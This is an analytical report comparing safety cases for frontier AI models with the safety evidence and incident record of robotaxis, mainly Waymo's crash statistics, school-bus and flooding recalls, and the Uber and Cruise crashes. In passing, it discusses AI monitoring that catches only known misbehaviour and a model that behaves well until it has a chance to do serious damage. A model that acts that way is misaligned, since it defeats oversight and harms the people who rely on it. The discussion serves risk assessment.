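OpenAI's recent wording emphasises layers of protection. The headings of its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, run from sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, through alignment tests and close monitoring inside the company, to protection against misuse and misalignment "at scale" after release. Layers help with an unforeseen failure if at least one works for a different reason from the others. 卜 reports that in its September guidelines, OpenAI asks for monitoring that reliably catches known types of misbehaviour. An unknown type might therefore get past that layer.

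### Two critiques from 2026, and the developers' reply

Feakins and colleagues object to the way Clymer and colleagues tie a safety case to a deployment decision. They think too many safety cases for frontier AI rest on little more than the developer having looked for problems in a finished model and found none. They want developers to use established safety engineering from the start of development until the model is withdrawn. Developers would keep a hazard log, which records each known hazard and what they have done about it, and a named person would formally decide whether to accept the remaining risk. In Britain, that person must normally reduce a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

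They also reject Clymer and colleagues' proposal that outsiders write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the safety case. British defence authorities considered and rejected risk cases, and their inventor had meant them to replace safety cases. That history doesn't show that using the two together would fail. Barrett and colleagues wrote three counter-cases against DeepMind's argument, which helped them challenge its reliance on evaluations and human oversight.

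A hazard log can't list a hazard nobody has thought of, so the proposal is stronger where it addresses design. If removing dangerous scientific material from the training data keeps a model from learning it, no unusual wording in a prompt will bring it out. Ziosi and colleagues cite early evidence that this can work for complex scientific knowledge, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Removing knowledge after training is less reliable, because determined users can often recover it.

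Ziosi and colleagues doubt the method more fundamentally, because safety cases were designed for mature technology and lose value when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. Safety cases "cannot rule out unknown risks", they write, so relying on them may create a false sense of safety, especially about unpredictable failures with severe effects. This is also true of cars, but ISO 21448 requires developers to evaluate the risk from unknown scenarios. Frontier AI developers seldom commit to anything similar. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 companies' published policies and found that most scored close to zero for commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The scores cover only published commitments, so some companies may do more in practice.

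The developers accept part of this criticism. OpenAI now wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, which partly meets what Feakins and colleagues ask for. It also acknowledges that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". This explanation is fair, but it weakens other arguments developers use. If each new level of capability brings surprises, a good result for one model is poor evidence about a more capable successor, and a safety margin measured on today's tasks may not last until the next round of tests.

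## Evidence from vehicles already on the road

Robotaxi companies have evidence that developers of frontier models lack. Their cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, on streets where police have long recorded human drivers' crashes.

A company can use this record to check the predictions it made before release. Suppose its simulations predicted 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, or ten in the fleet's first 20 million miles, and the fleet has 25. If the prediction were right, the probability of a count that high would be less than 1 in 10,000. The company should then doubt everything else the simulations predicted, including the rates of outcomes too rare to have happened yet.

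A safety case can also compare the fleet's record with that of human drivers, which doesn't require anyone to trust the simulations. The fleet will encounter hazards that nobody listed, so its logs are a good place to look for them.

### Waymo's twelve readiness criteria

Waymo described the structure of its safety case in 2023. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) summarises that structure as three layers: architectural (the vehicle, sensors and computers), behavioural (how the car drives) and operational (services such as remote assistance and maintenance). The structure also follows safety over time. Safety first emerges from careful development, then becomes a prediction that reviewers must find acceptable before release. The company gains confidence in that prediction as the fleet drives.

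The 2025 paper adds the criteria that Waymo uses to approve a release:

| Criterion | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Analysis of hazards from faults, insufficiencies and misuse |
| 2. Cybersecurity | Weaknesses an attacker could exploit |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| 4. Collision avoidance | Results against a reference driver in conflicts that others start |
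| 5. Predicted collision risk | Predicted collisions per million miles, by severity, against human drivers |
| 6. Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving |
| 7. Rules of the road | Violations per mile, or success rates per encounter, for priority rules |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| 9. High severity | Coverage of scenarios with high injury potential, and how often new ones turn up |
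| 10. Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each known bug |
| 11. Risk management | Missing or inadequate requirements, and progress in fixing them |
| 12. Field safety | Monitoring for new risks in service, with the option of suspending it |

Waymo's safety case argues that this review process works. It has a branch for each criterion, supporting the claims that the criterion is reasonable and that Waymo's method can credibly show whether a release meets it. An unsafe release that passes the review therefore counts against the process as well as the release.

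Waymo does not combine the twelve results into one number, because Favarò and colleagues consider a fully quantitative total "not currently achievable". The owner of each method reports to a steering committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. No criterion outranks the others, though a single event has blocked a release. Waymo sets the targets before each evaluation. The paper doesn't include them, so outsiders can compare the fleet with human drivers but not with Waymo's own targets.

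The board also decides where and how much the cars may drive. A mileage cap is useful when little is known about a new city. If the company can show only that serious crashes happen less than once every five million miles, a cap of 500,000 miles keeps the expected number of serious crashes below 0.1.

Most of the criteria deal with known hazards. The ninth, which covers the rate at which new dangerous scenarios are discovered, and the twelfth, which covers fleet monitoring, bear most directly on situations nobody has seen. The eleventh can expose a missing requirement after the car has behaved badly on the road or in simulation. The fifth is more like an endurance test, because it counts actual collisions and the simulated outcomes of near-collisions, whatever caused them.

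### Waymo's crash record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the main peer-reviewed study and covers 56.7 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver, up to January 2025. Waymo's researchers reported significantly lower rates than human drivers for crashes with any injury, an airbag deployment, or a serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with an injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

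By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles. The next table gives Waymo's results for Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from applying the exact Poisson method to the counts, and they do not account for uncertainty in the human rates.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
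|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The figures include every crash in which a Waymo hit something or was hit, regardless of fault, unless the Waymo was in a valid parking space. Waymos had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and seven involving pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169.

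Front-to-rear crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% for human drivers, even though their rate has almost halved. A crash type's share of all crashes therefore doesn't show how often it happens. Most other companies don't publish their mileage, so readers can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, which allows it to include every company that files crash reports.

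### Disputes over the human benchmark

Waymo calculates human crash rates from police records and traffic counts in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. This adjustment is reasonable because crash rates vary so much by place. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. If Waymo compared its San Francisco record with the Phoenix benchmark, the reduction would be 66% instead of 90%.

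Waymo also adjusts its estimate of the injury crash rate for human drivers upward, because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Nobody knows exactly how large this correction should be in each city, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, since the overall reduction would be about 74% without any correction.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, made its own comparison using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had a crash rate 68% lower than human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. The overall rate of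 injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's figure. The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes is therefore strong, while comparisons of minor crashes depend more on judgement about which ones to count.

Another critic, Henry Liu of the University of Michigan, objects to the comparison because Waymo controls which data it releases. He says in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) that he has seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data. IIHS has since provided an independent analysis, but it had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

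Koopman points out that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. He assumes that a robotaxi is empty half the time and has one occupant otherwise, while a taxi alternates between one occupant and two. On average, the robotaxi then has a third as many people on board who could be hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether the car is occupied, have fallen by about as much as injuries. This is a good answer for crashes in general, but it doesn't show how much of the 95% reduction in serious injuries comes from empty seats.

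The average human driver may also be too easy a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody records how far they drive. Insurance data allow a partial test. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an analysis of 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance.

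Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* argues that regulators should require a comparison of autonomous vehicles with professional for-hire drivers, whom it considers safer than everyday drivers. Open Plans researchers reported that Waymo had more serious crashes per mile than New York's for-hire fleet but retracted that analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). Professional drivers would be a better benchmark for a taxi service than everyday drivers, but Waymo says no public data cover these drivers' crashes and mileage for a wide range of outcomes.

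### Deaths are still too rare to compare

The mileage is enough to show that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes, airbag deployments and serious crashes than human drivers on surface streets in these five cities combined. It is not enough to show the same for deaths. Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumed no deaths. By January 2026, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes, though Zipper notes that the cars were not directly responsible for either. With two deaths, the required distance rises to about 578 million miles.

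Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, calculated a rate of one death per 64 million miles, based on two deaths in the 127 million miles driven at the time. That is worse than the American average of about one per 80 million. But two deaths over that distance are compatible with a true rate anywhere between one per 18 million miles and one per 520 million.

The comparison also counts deaths inconsistently. The national figure counts each death once and divides by the miles of all vehicles, while a fleet's figure includes any death in a crash that involved one of its cars. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so this method makes a fleet look worse than it is. Raifman agrees that Waymo hasn't driven far enough for a clear conclusion.

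Koopman estimates that a clear comparison with human drivers would take around two billion miles, over which humans would cause about 25 deaths. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would need more than eight more years to reach two billion, though its fleet is growing.

For now, Waymo counts deaths in the same category as serious injuries. This is sensible, because counting serious injuries alone would make a car whose crashes tended to kill people look safer than it is. But inferring a low death rate from the three crashes in this category is an extrapolation from near-failures, and it assumes that serious crashes turn fatal about as often as they do with human drivers. Liu suspects that robotaxi passengers are less likely to wear seat belts, which would mean more of them die in crashes of the same severity.

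### How a good average can hide a specific hazard

Suppose the school-bus company's fleet has Waymo's average rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Over 100 million miles, it would have 67 injury crashes, compared with 377 for human drivers. Now suppose the cars also illegally pass 200 stopped school buses over that distance and hit a child on two of those occasions. The total rises to 69, and the reduction relative to human drivers falls from 82.2% to 81.7%. Chance alone would typically move the total by about eight crashes. If human drivers would have hit 0.1 children at bus stops over the same distance, the fleet is 20 times as dangerous there, even though its average crash rate has hardly changed.

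The crash statistics don't include the 198 buses that the cars passed without hitting anyone. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) makes the same objection to the IIHS study, which doesn't cover cars passing school buses or blocking emergency vehicles.

In Austin, the school district recorded 24 school bus violations by Waymo's fleet of about 200 cars. When a television station asked about the latest violation, the company cited its twelvefold reduction in pedestrian injuries. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman calls this response a sleight of hand. He compares Waymo's rate of 12 violations for every 100 cars with a rate of about 1% for human drivers, based on about 7,000 violations in an area of roughly 700,000 residents.

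The comparison is rough because robotaxis spend much more of the day on the road than private cars. If each robotaxi drives five times as far as a private car, the gap shrinks from twelvefold to about 2.4-fold. A proper comparison needs a rate per stopped bus that each group met, which is the kind of rate Waymo's seventh criterion calls for.

Koopman also notes that about 98% of the drivers who got a ticket did not get a second one that semester. Waymo's violations, however, continued after a software fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the federal regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 of the company's vehicles in November 2026. The regulator said that most of the known incidents came after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

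The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* takes the other side, arguing that odd mistakes matter only in proportion to how often they occur, and that Waymo's cars endanger people roughly 80% to 90% less often than human drivers do. That is a good reason to let the cars replace human drivers, but a poor one for leaving the school-bus problem alone, since Waymo could restrict its cars near buses and keep nearly all of the benefit.

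Koopman wants a robotaxi to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in every specific situation. Favarò and colleagues consider averages versus individual behaviour a false choice and require evidence of both. By that standard, the pedestrian record couldn't show whether the vehicles were safe around buses.

### Why a record may not carry over

A safety record in one city doesn't establish the risk in another. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, which it reports as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over that distance, and a fleet no better than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. The evidence for injury crashes of all severities is much stronger, because Waymo had seven where human drivers would have had about 56. So there is good evidence that Waymo's general ability to avoid injury crashes carried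 over to Atlanta, but not yet that its ability to avoid serious ones did. None of the five cities gets much snow, so the record doesn't cover driving in snow.

Waymo cautioned against extrapolating its safety performance from one place to another when critics compared its national record with that of New York's for-hire fleet. Its case for expansion relies instead on the review process, and it argues that results in existing cities build confidence that the same process will produce similar results in new ones. This inference is weaker than it may appear, because Waymo has to identify what is different about a new city before it can test for those differences.

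Road type raises a similar problem. Liu objects that Waymo has mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo's benchmark also excludes freeways, so the comparison is fair for the streets it covers, but the record provides no evidence about freeway driving. A car that stops in its lane when it can't handle a situation may be only a nuisance at 25 miles per hour, but the same behavior may be a serious danger at 65.

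Crash records are harder to separate by software version. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions because splitting them would weaken the statistics, and it notes that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after a major update. At Waymo's mid-2026 pace, a version that stayed in service for one month would cover about 17 million miles. Human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes over that distance, enough to detect a large decline in safety, but fewer than four serious ones and about 0.2 deaths. A new version's own record can therefore confirm that it still avoids ordinary crashes, but any claim about deaths has to rest on older versions and on tests before release.

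### Releasing cars before the evidence is complete

A company can't justify putting self-driving cars on the road while it is very uncertain about their risk, but it needs experience on the road to reduce that uncertainty enough. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) proposes allowing release when the company has good reason to expect an acceptable level of risk, even though the margin of error may still include unacceptable levels. The company must commit to monitoring the cars closely and correcting problems quickly. The approach also requires as much testing as is practicable, rigorous engineering and a strong safety culture.

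Their example shows why the margin stays wide. A company simulates ten billion miles, using data from 100 million miles of real driving, and then tests its cars for another ten million miles. An event that happens once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the data and a 90% chance of not occurring in the tests. If there are 50 such events, about 18 will be missing from the data, and the simulated miles won't help with those if the simulator doesn't include them. Together, those 18 events will occur about once every 5.4 million miles.

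Koopman and Wagner want companies to investigate every incident, including near misses, which are normally far more common than injuries. They reject the usual recall process, in which a company waits for a clear pattern of accidents before acting. They also warn against releasing a poor system on the promise that updates will fix it. The weakness of their proposal is that it requires trusting a company to find, admit and fix problems, and outsiders can judge whether it does so only after problems have occurred.

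Outsiders and managers can more easily measure how often surprises appear. Waymo's ninth criterion uses the rate at which new high-injury scenarios are discovered as evidence about those still undiscovered, by much the same reasoning as a Good–Turing estimate. For example, a company could delay expansion until new dangerous scenarios turn up less than once in ten million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, 30 million miles without one would support the claim that the rate is that low. A fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter might still discover up to five each quarter, so the company would also need evidence that few of them hurt anyone.

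The discovery rate tends to fall as a fleet repeats the same streets, so a company entering a new city should restart the count. Waymo describes its use of the rate as qualitative and gives no threshold.

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, uses safety performance indicators. These are measurements from service that engineers tie directly to the safety case. They include injuries, but also earlier signs of trouble. The invented school-bus company might choose these:

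| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises an extended stop arm | Stopped buses the car failed to recognise, found by reviewing video | 1 in 10,000 encounters |
| The car waits until the arm folds | Cars that moved off too early | 1 in 10,000 encounters |
| A car that can't interpret the scene stops and calls for help | Confusing scenes in which the car neither stopped nor called | 1 in 1,000 such scenes |

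If the true rate were within the limit, there would be at most a 2% chance of a car moving off too early within the first 200 encounters. A single violation that early would give the company good reason to doubt the claim, long before a child was hurt and regardless of the average crash rate. The company would also know which part of the safety case to reconsider. But an indicator works only for a claim that somebody has written down, and only if the company can detect violations that the car itself missed, which is why the first indicator relies on a separate review of the video.

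### Why frontier models have no crash benchmark

Developers of frontier models can also monitor their systems in service. They can count how often filters block a request or an agent takes an action it shouldn't, and look for kinds of request that the evaluations left out. Because a popular model handles so many conversations, monitoring can reveal failures too rare for any evaluation to catch. Developers could attach indicators to claims, as UL 4600 does, for example by sampling conversations to check that a filter is switched on and works.

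*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes this kind of monitoring, which makes events visible, from studies that compare the number of harmful events with the opportunities for them. Such studies, including Waymo's crash studies, provide stronger evidence for comparisons. A similar study of a frontier model would be difficult for several reasons.

A deployment record is weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for a robotaxi. A robotaxi's sensors usually register a crash when it happens, but if someone uses a model's answer to attack a company's computers, the harm may come weeks later, and the developer may never hear of it. Use is also harder to measure, because a "conversation" with a model could be a request for a recipe or a week of unsupervised programming, while a mile is always the same length. The most important difference is that models have no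 human benchmark. Police count the crashes of millions of drivers doing the same job as a robotaxi, but nobody counts how often human advisers help an attacker, and no human can work as thousands of copies at once. For the catastrophes that frontier safety cases are mainly about, the number humans would be expected to cause over any practical period may be close to zero, so a model's clean record would prove very little.

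For a narrower benchmark, a software company could compare how often changes written by a model and by its own engineers cause outages, provided the changes are of similar difficulty and go through the same review. This would help assess the risk of accidents like CrowdStrike's faulty update, which the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case raised, but not the risk from a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious damage.

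## Driverless-car incidents and the claims they tested

An incident can directly test a single premise in a safety case, whereas an average crash rate is poor evidence about any one premise. American incidents since 2018 have tested three claims: that the company foresaw the hazard in its analysis, that a car will stop or request help when its software can't interpret a situation, and that engineers can fix a hazard once somebody finds it. In some cases the company put the claim on record, and in others the claim is inferred from the company's software or conduct.

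### Uber in Tempe and a pedestrian away from a crossing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any marked crossing. The safety driver behind the wheel was looking at a phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published its findings in 2019. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 110 metres away. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing the road away from a marked crossing. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was walking steadily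 into the car's path.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and relied on the safety driver in the meantime. The car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have cut the speed at impact to about 15 miles per hour, but the car hit the pedestrian at 39. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking because it could interfere with the test system.

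Uber had no published safety case at the time, so its claim to have covered the hazards of Tempe's streets is inferred from its decision to test there. The NTSB found that Uber had not accounted for people crossing the road between crossings, which happens every day. Any list of crash types would have included pedestrians, so the mistake was in a more detailed assumption about where pedestrians walk.

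After the crash, Uber suspended its tests and removed the one-second delay. It told investigators that in a simulation of the same approach, its revised software braked more than four seconds before the original impact. It later published a framework for a safety case. The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. Both the catalogue and the fallback had therefore failed, and Uber had made the fallback more likely to fail by relying on a bored safety driver to catch whatever the software missed.

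### What a fallback has to do

In a car without a safety driver, the software has to manage its own fallback, usually by stopping somewhere safe. It may also contact remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice. That person might confirm that a traffic light is red, for example, while the software still does the driving.

A good fallback makes up for an incomplete catalogue, but Koopman argues that remote assistance is safe only if four things go right:

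- The car knows when to ask.
- The assistant understands the situation, including anything relevant that happened before the call.
- The assistant has enough time and enough control over the car to resolve the problem.
- The assistant rarely makes a mistake, because the car often has no way to correct one.

He rejects the industry's description of the service as optional advice, and wants companies to train and monitor assistants as part of the safety system. His list leaves out the condition that the fallback manoeuvre must itself be safe, which matters when the car acts without asking anyone.

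### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at around 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

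Pulling over after a minor collision is often sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Cruise had programmed its cars to stay put or pull over depending on the type of collision. This car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. According to an analysis that Cruise commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent, the woman's legs were visible in a side camera's view throughout, but the software did not track them.

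According to Cruise's recall filing, the company intended its cars to remain stationary after a crash like this one. That claim depended on the car correctly identifying what it had hit. A perception failure that makes a fallback necessary can therefore also make the car choose the wrong fallback. A developer can reduce this dependence by having the car stay where it is after any contact with a person, or whenever it cannot account for somebody it was tracking a moment earlier. Staying put has its own risks, but it avoids dragging a person under the car.

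Cruise updated the software and recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. It estimated that without the update, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might have occurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that such collisions happen no more than once every 10 million miles, a company would need to drive 30 million miles without one. Road testing was therefore unlikely to have shown this, but an engineer could have identified the hazard quickly by asking what might be under the car after a crash.

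California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash and said the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise later admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Anyone relying on a company to find and fix its own hazards also relies on it to report them honestly. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so the repaired fallback never built up a long record in driverless service.

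### The San Francisco power cut

A driverless car that detects uncertainty and sends a sensible request for guidance can still cause trouble if nobody answers. On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stalled at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service until the next day.

Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

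An invented example shows why staffing that works on an ordinary day may not work in a blackout. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request for help an hour, and each request takes an assistant half a minute to answer. The requests keep about eight assistants busy, so a team of 12 has some slack. If all 1,000 cars send a request at the same moment, the same team needs about 42 minutes to answer them all. The ordinary-day calculation assumes that cars need help independently, but a blackout makes them need it at the same time.

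Waymo's account describes the design, but we only infer that Waymo claimed to have enough assistants for a citywide event, because it kept the cars on the road. The fallback partly worked, since a stopped car is less dangerous than one that drives blindly through a junction, but hundreds of stopped cars can delay ambulances. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces requests for assistance but makes safety depend more on the software's judgement at those junctions. Koopman wants companies to plan for surges in requests from hurricanes and earthquakes as well. An earthquake could also disable the mobile network that carries the requests.

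### Waymo's school-bus recall

Earlier examples used an invented school-bus company, but Waymo has had real trouble with school buses. This is the best-documented test of whether a company can fix a known hazard.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to remain stopped for a school bus, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it, according to *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and cited media reports as the reason in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

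Meanwhile, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded similar violations. The school district had reported 19 by late November. In one, the car passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it and "while the student was still in the road", according to a district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025).

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had caused no known problems of this kind until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive on to clear the road.

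So the hazard came from an interaction between an old feature and a new one, each with a reasonable purpose. Waymo had no doubt tested the release, but the assumption that the new version was no worse than the old one was false near school buses. A company needs this assumption to count the old version's miles as evidence for the new one.

Waymo's own monitoring detected the problem. The company traced the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then went on. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events identified the cause. Waymo decided on 30 October to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule, and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall of 3,067 vehicles followed on 10 December. A recall of this kind is mainly a legal filing, and it can come after the repair because Waymo owns the cars and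 updates them remotely. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

Waymo said that the update had made its cars better than human drivers at these encounters, and it refused the Austin district's request to suspend service while children were travelling to and from school, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported. The district objected that five violations had occurred after Waymo's letter of 5 November reassuring it about the software. But installation took until 17 November, so some of the cars may still have been running the old version, which weakens the objection.

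Later violations are harder to explain away. Waymo tested its software on the district's own buses in December, but the district had counted 24 violations by 20 January, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026). One of them happened on 12 January, and the NTSB's investigators reconstructed it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

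At about 7:55 that morning, a school bus stopped on a four-lane road in clear weather, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and stopped, the first vehicle to do so. Its system then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop, four of them before the Waymo did.

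The car did what a fallback argument requires by stopping when it was uncertain and sending the right question to a human, but the answer made it less safe. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car was moving to clear the road for a priority vehicle, so Waymo may have fixed the fault described in its recall and still had cars passing buses for a different reason, which would leave children at risk. A claim that engineers have fixed a cause is much narrower than a claim that they have removed the hazard, which is what parents, school districts and regulators care about.

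Forty days before the event, NHTSA had already asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around stopped buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed. One possible safeguard is to require a second remote assistant to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. Both assistants could misread the same poor video, but making a car wait needlessly for half a minute does little harm.

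On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

This refutes the idea that the November 2025 update solved the problem, but it doesn't show that the update had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete. In an invented example with 12 incidents in those two months and 13 in the following four, most incidents would come after the fix even though the fix nearly halved the monthly rate. The regulator's actual total is not public. A proper assessment needs the number of stopped buses the cars encountered in each period, which NHTSA requested in December 2025.

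Waymo says it has had no citations for passing school buses since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Excluding the summer holiday, that is about five months of school. If citations had continued at even one a month, the chance of none in that time would be less than 1%. So the cars' behavior around school buses probably improved, unless cameras or police were recording fewer violations. If it did improve, the repair took several attempts over about half a year, during which Waymo continued to drive near school buses.

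Koopman speculates that retraining may fail in cases like this because of end-to-end learning, in which one large network learns to drive directly from examples, so that engineers have no separate rule to correct. This theory isn't needed to explain the original fault, as Waymo describes it, or the assistant's wrong answer, but it might explain some of the other violations.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, Waymo described the defect as one where its cars might slow but not stop when they detected such water on faster roads.

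The claim that slowing down was a sufficient response is inferred from how the car behaved. The car detected the flood and slowed down, which was the first part of the fallback, but it failed because it treated the flood as a reason for caution when it needed to stop. An indicator that counted only undetected floods would have recorded this event as a success.

Waymo narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) the same day by changing its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. It called this an interim remedy and was still developing a permanent one when it filed the recall in May.

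Later that month, Waymo cars encountered floodwater in Atlanta. One had to be recovered, a handful of others were held up, and Waymo paused its service there, as FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reported. The April restrictions concerned faster roads, so they may not have covered the streets these cars were on. Even so, the incident shows a difficulty with excluding floods from the ODD. Unlike a freeway, which is always on the map, a flash flood can arrive before it is forecast, so the company still needs a car that stops at the water's edge.

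### Freeway work zones

According to Parks in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. By the following summer it had found a hazard, withdrawn from freeways, updated its software and returned. That autumn, its cars entered closed lanes again.

The first half of the sequence below comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) covers the autumn events, drawing on the second recall filing. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* describes California's order, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the size of the November recall.

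| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix |
| After 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how it handles closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
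| 16 June | Waymo starts installing a software update |
| 25 June | Cars begin returning to freeways |
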